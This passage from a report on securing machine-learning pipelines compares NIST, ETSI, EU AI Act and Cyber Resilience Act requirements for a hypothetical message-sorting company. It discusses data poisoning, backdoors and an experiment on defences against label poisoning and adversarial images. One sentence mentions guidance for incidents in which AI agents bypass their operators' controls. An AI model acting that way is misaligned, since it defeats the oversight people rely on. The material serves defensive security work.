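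## Standards, laws and evidence of adoption

So far the sorting company has chosen its controls by asking how an attacker could get in. Standards bodies and legislators have also written lists of controls, and a customer, auditor or regulator may ask the company to show that it follows one. Most of these lists are advice. The main EU laws either don't cover a program that sorts a company's own messages or don't fully apply yet.

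### Status in December 2026

The most detailed American list is NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It adds tasks for data, weights and training to NIST's general framework for secure software and is meant to be read with it. A 2023 executive order commissioned the document. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept the document on its list of final publications. NIST is revising the general framework and planned to finish the draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), by 31 March 2026.

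NIST is also writing *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each security outcome. NIST's project page is now called *Cyber SI Profile* because a recent executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

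The European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which has 13 principles divided into 72 provisions. Many provisions use the word "shall", but they bind only companies that claim to meet the standard or have promised to in a contract. For five of the principles, ETSI refers readers to the countermeasures in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS, a companion to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, helps security teams list possible attacks but doesn't require anything.

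Two EU laws set binding requirements. Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

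| Document | Status in December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's development practices (SP 800-218A) | Final since 26 July 2024 | Advice |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of 16 December 2025; NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November 2026 | Advice |
| ETSI's baseline standard (EN 304 223) | Adopted on 8 December 2025; national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
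| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue that MITRE keeps updating | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Binding on providers of high-risk systems |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Binding on manufacturers |

### What the documents ask for

NIST, ETSI and Article 15 largely agree on training data. NIST gives high priority to checking data for poisoning and tampering before use, and asks developers to record which data have no known origin. ETSI requires developers to repeat their checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback, which the sorting company does every Monday. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". For systems that keep learning, it also requires developers to limit feedback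 loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The gang that skewed the fraud labels exploited such a loop. None of the three specifies how much poisoned data a check must detect.

NIST recommends verifying where external models came from, scanning them and testing them thoroughly. ETSI requires users to rerun the evaluations and to justify in writing any choice of a poorly documented model. It also tells developers to manage the risk from functions they don't need, such as image input in a system that only reads text. The vLLM flaw is an example of that risk, since it could be exploited only on models that accept video.

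NIST mentions safe file formats only as something to "consider", under a task it rates low priority, and ETSI doesn't mention them. That priority seems too low, given the danger of pickle files and how easy it is to switch to safetensors.

NIST's advice on model weights is stricter than the sorting company's access table. NIST recommends allowing only indirect access to weights, and suggests that developers consider preventing all human access. The data scientist would then send test messages to a candidate model through a service instead of copying the file. A thief with her password couldn't download the weights either, but the data scientist would need another way to examine activations or search for triggers.

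NIST recommends that build systems have separate environments and continuous monitoring for exposed passwords. Monitoring alone would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, whose team noticed the leaked key but never revoked it. ETSI requires a tested recovery plan and recommends being able to restore a known good state. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials and to fix vulnerabilities without delay. Manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

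NIST's practices do not cover deployment, so ETSI's standard is more useful there. It requires logs of system and user actions and recommends searching them for drift and signs of poisoning.

Companies should not follow some of this advice literally. NIST says that developers should log all inputs and outputs, but the sorting company is safer keeping message text out of its logs. ETSI requires companies to securely delete the relevant data when they decommission a model. If the sorting company treated the model it replaces each Monday as decommissioned, it would delete the versions and snapshots it needs to investigate an attack or roll back.

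### The company's duties and the supplier's

ETSI assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator deploys it, and a data custodian controls the data. The sorting company has all three roles, and it counts as a developer because fine-tuning a model is adapting it.

| Matter | Sorting company | Supplier of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (ETSI) | Check each week's messages and tell users if their data retrain the model | Document where public data came from and how it obtained them |
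| Model files (ETSI) | Assess the supplier's model and rerun evaluations | Publish hashes of the model's components |
| Operation (ETSI) | Keep logs and a tested recovery plan | Supply security updates where possible |
| AI Act | Article 15 does not apply to this use | Duties for general-purpose models, with exemptions for many open ones |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None for a program it uses only in-house | Depends on whether it supplies the model commercially |

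The AI Act classifies a system by its use, so companies with similar models can have very different duties. Its high-risk list includes classifying emergency calls but not sorting messages about bills and deliveries. If the company sold its sorter to an ambulance service to classify emergency calls, it would have to meet Article 15 from December 2027. If it sold the sorter as installable software, it would probably also become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act.

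For now, the General Data Protection Regulation is the law that most clearly binds the company, if it handles the data of people in the EU. It requires security appropriate to the risk for personal data, which the customer messages certainly contain. It therefore covers access to the snapshots, and arguably the weights if the model has memorised messages. It doesn't specify how to look for a backdoor.

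The division of duties works poorly for open-weight models. NIST suggests that the parties sign an agreement stating who performs each task and how each party will prove it has done so. A company that downloads a model from a hub accepts a licence but usually has no such agreement, and the supplier has not promised to answer its questions. The AI Act exempts the developers of many open models from having to give technical documentation to companies that build on them, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. ETSI also concedes that some of its provisions for developers apply less to open-source models. The company must therefore rely mainly on its own intake checks, although it knows far less about the base model than the supplier does.

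Some guidance applies only to suppliers of the most capable models. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, NSA and CISA have issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, including cases in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls. One practice is for the developer to confirm that it has contained an incident before letting the agents resume work.

### What companies do in practice

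Surveys of security practice in machine learning are few and small. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the number of defences they used depended on whether they had encountered threats or expected to become a target. Neither sample represents companies in general, and both surveys predate all the documents in the table of statuses except the early versions of ATLAS.

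Counts of public projects are better evidence of what people do than surveys, because they don't rely on self-reporting, but each count covers only one control. Only about 9% of the projects that Tanaka and colleagues examined had a waiting period for new packages, and signed commits were rare on Hugging Face. Companies' private pipelines may be better or worse.

No published study seems to have tested whether companies that follow any of these documents have fewer incidents. Such a study would be hard to do well. If companies add defences after an attack, as the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests, those with the most defences may also report the most attacks. Companies with better monitoring also find more incidents, including backdoors that others never look for. A fair test could introduce the same controls at randomly chosen companies, then run harmless test attacks against both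 those companies and the ones not chosen.

### What the SecMLOps paper tested

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing a whole programme. Their framework defines eight security roles and calls for access controls, signed training records, audit logs and plans for rollback. They apply it on paper to a system that detects pedestrians in photographs. The experiment, however, tests only four ways of making the model itself more robust:

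- mixing pieces of different training images
- stopping training when results on separate images no longer improve
- training on deliberately altered images
- transferring what one model has learned to another (distillation)

The researchers trained the detector on 2,975 street photographs and tested it on 500. One attack moved pedestrian labels onto objects such as trees with a probability of 10%. Two others, FGSM and DeepFool, made small, calculated changes to the test images to mislead the model. The table gives the miss rate, the share of clearly visible pedestrians that the detector missed, averaged over nine levels of sensitivity.

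| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences greatly improved performance under attack but reduced it by 1.5 percentage points when there was no attack. Stronger settings reduced it much more. In a separate comparison, doubling the size of the changes in the altered training images raised the miss rate from 16.35% to 23.65% and increased training from 320 passes over the data to 450. An undefended model needed 290 passes.

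The defended system took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. The input checks, which took 5 to 8 milliseconds, are a more likely cause of the increase than training on altered images, which is the explanation Zhang and colleagues give. Such training changes a model's weights but not the number of calculations it performs. Monitoring used another 2.3 GB of memory and 12–15% more processor time.

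The sorting company can learn little about its own programme from these results. The poisoning attack corrupted labels in general and did not plant a backdoor, so the experiment can't show whether the defences would have stopped Kestrel-9. Nobody tried to steal a password, replace a file or get past an approval rule. The combination of early stopping and altered images sometimes matched or outperformed all four defences, which is a useful finding, but about training methods. Zhang and colleagues warn that their settings could be counterproductive in other fields, and that eight roles may overwhelm a small team.

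### Paperwork and verification

A common criticism of these frameworks is that they overlap and add more paperwork than security. NIST and ETSI both ask for staff training, threat models, least privilege, provenance records and hashes, but with different wording and numbering. A company that must satisfy both has to either describe each control twice or maintain a table mapping one list to the other. Some provisions also suit weekly retraining poorly. ETSI requires operators to notify users before updating a model, which could mean sending support staff 52 notices a year. A single notice of the Monday schedule would be more sensible.

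An auditor can also tick off a control on a list without testing whether it works. Before the October attack, an auditor could have ticked off LiteLLM's signing, trusted publishing and second approval, none of which stopped the attacker. NIST calls its document "not a checklist to follow" and tells companies to choose tasks according to their risks, but an auditor with limited time may well use it as a checklist.

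The argument for shared lists is that they give buyers and auditors something definite to ask for. NIST describes its framework as a common language for producers and acquirers. If a buyer asks a supplier for task PS.2.1, both know that this means hashes or signatures, and the buyer can check a hash in minutes. Even a voluntary or unfinished list can matter. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says regulators, auditors and plaintiffs may use the Cyber AI Profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The sorting company has some reason to read the profile, since Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that customer service is one of the draft's examples.

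This defence is convincing for testable provisions, but much less so for requirements like ETSI's that all staff stay aware of the latest threats. Even a good test goes out of date quickly when the model changes every week. ETSI (2026) acknowledges that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that retrain, and has published a method for automated, continuing assessment. The sorting company's release gate already produces much of the evidence such an assessment would need.

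A buyer or auditor can learn more from a demonstration than from a policy document. They could give the company a model file with one changed byte and see whether the servers refuse it, or ask the person on call to restore last month's model. They could also pick a revoked key and have somebody try to log in with it.
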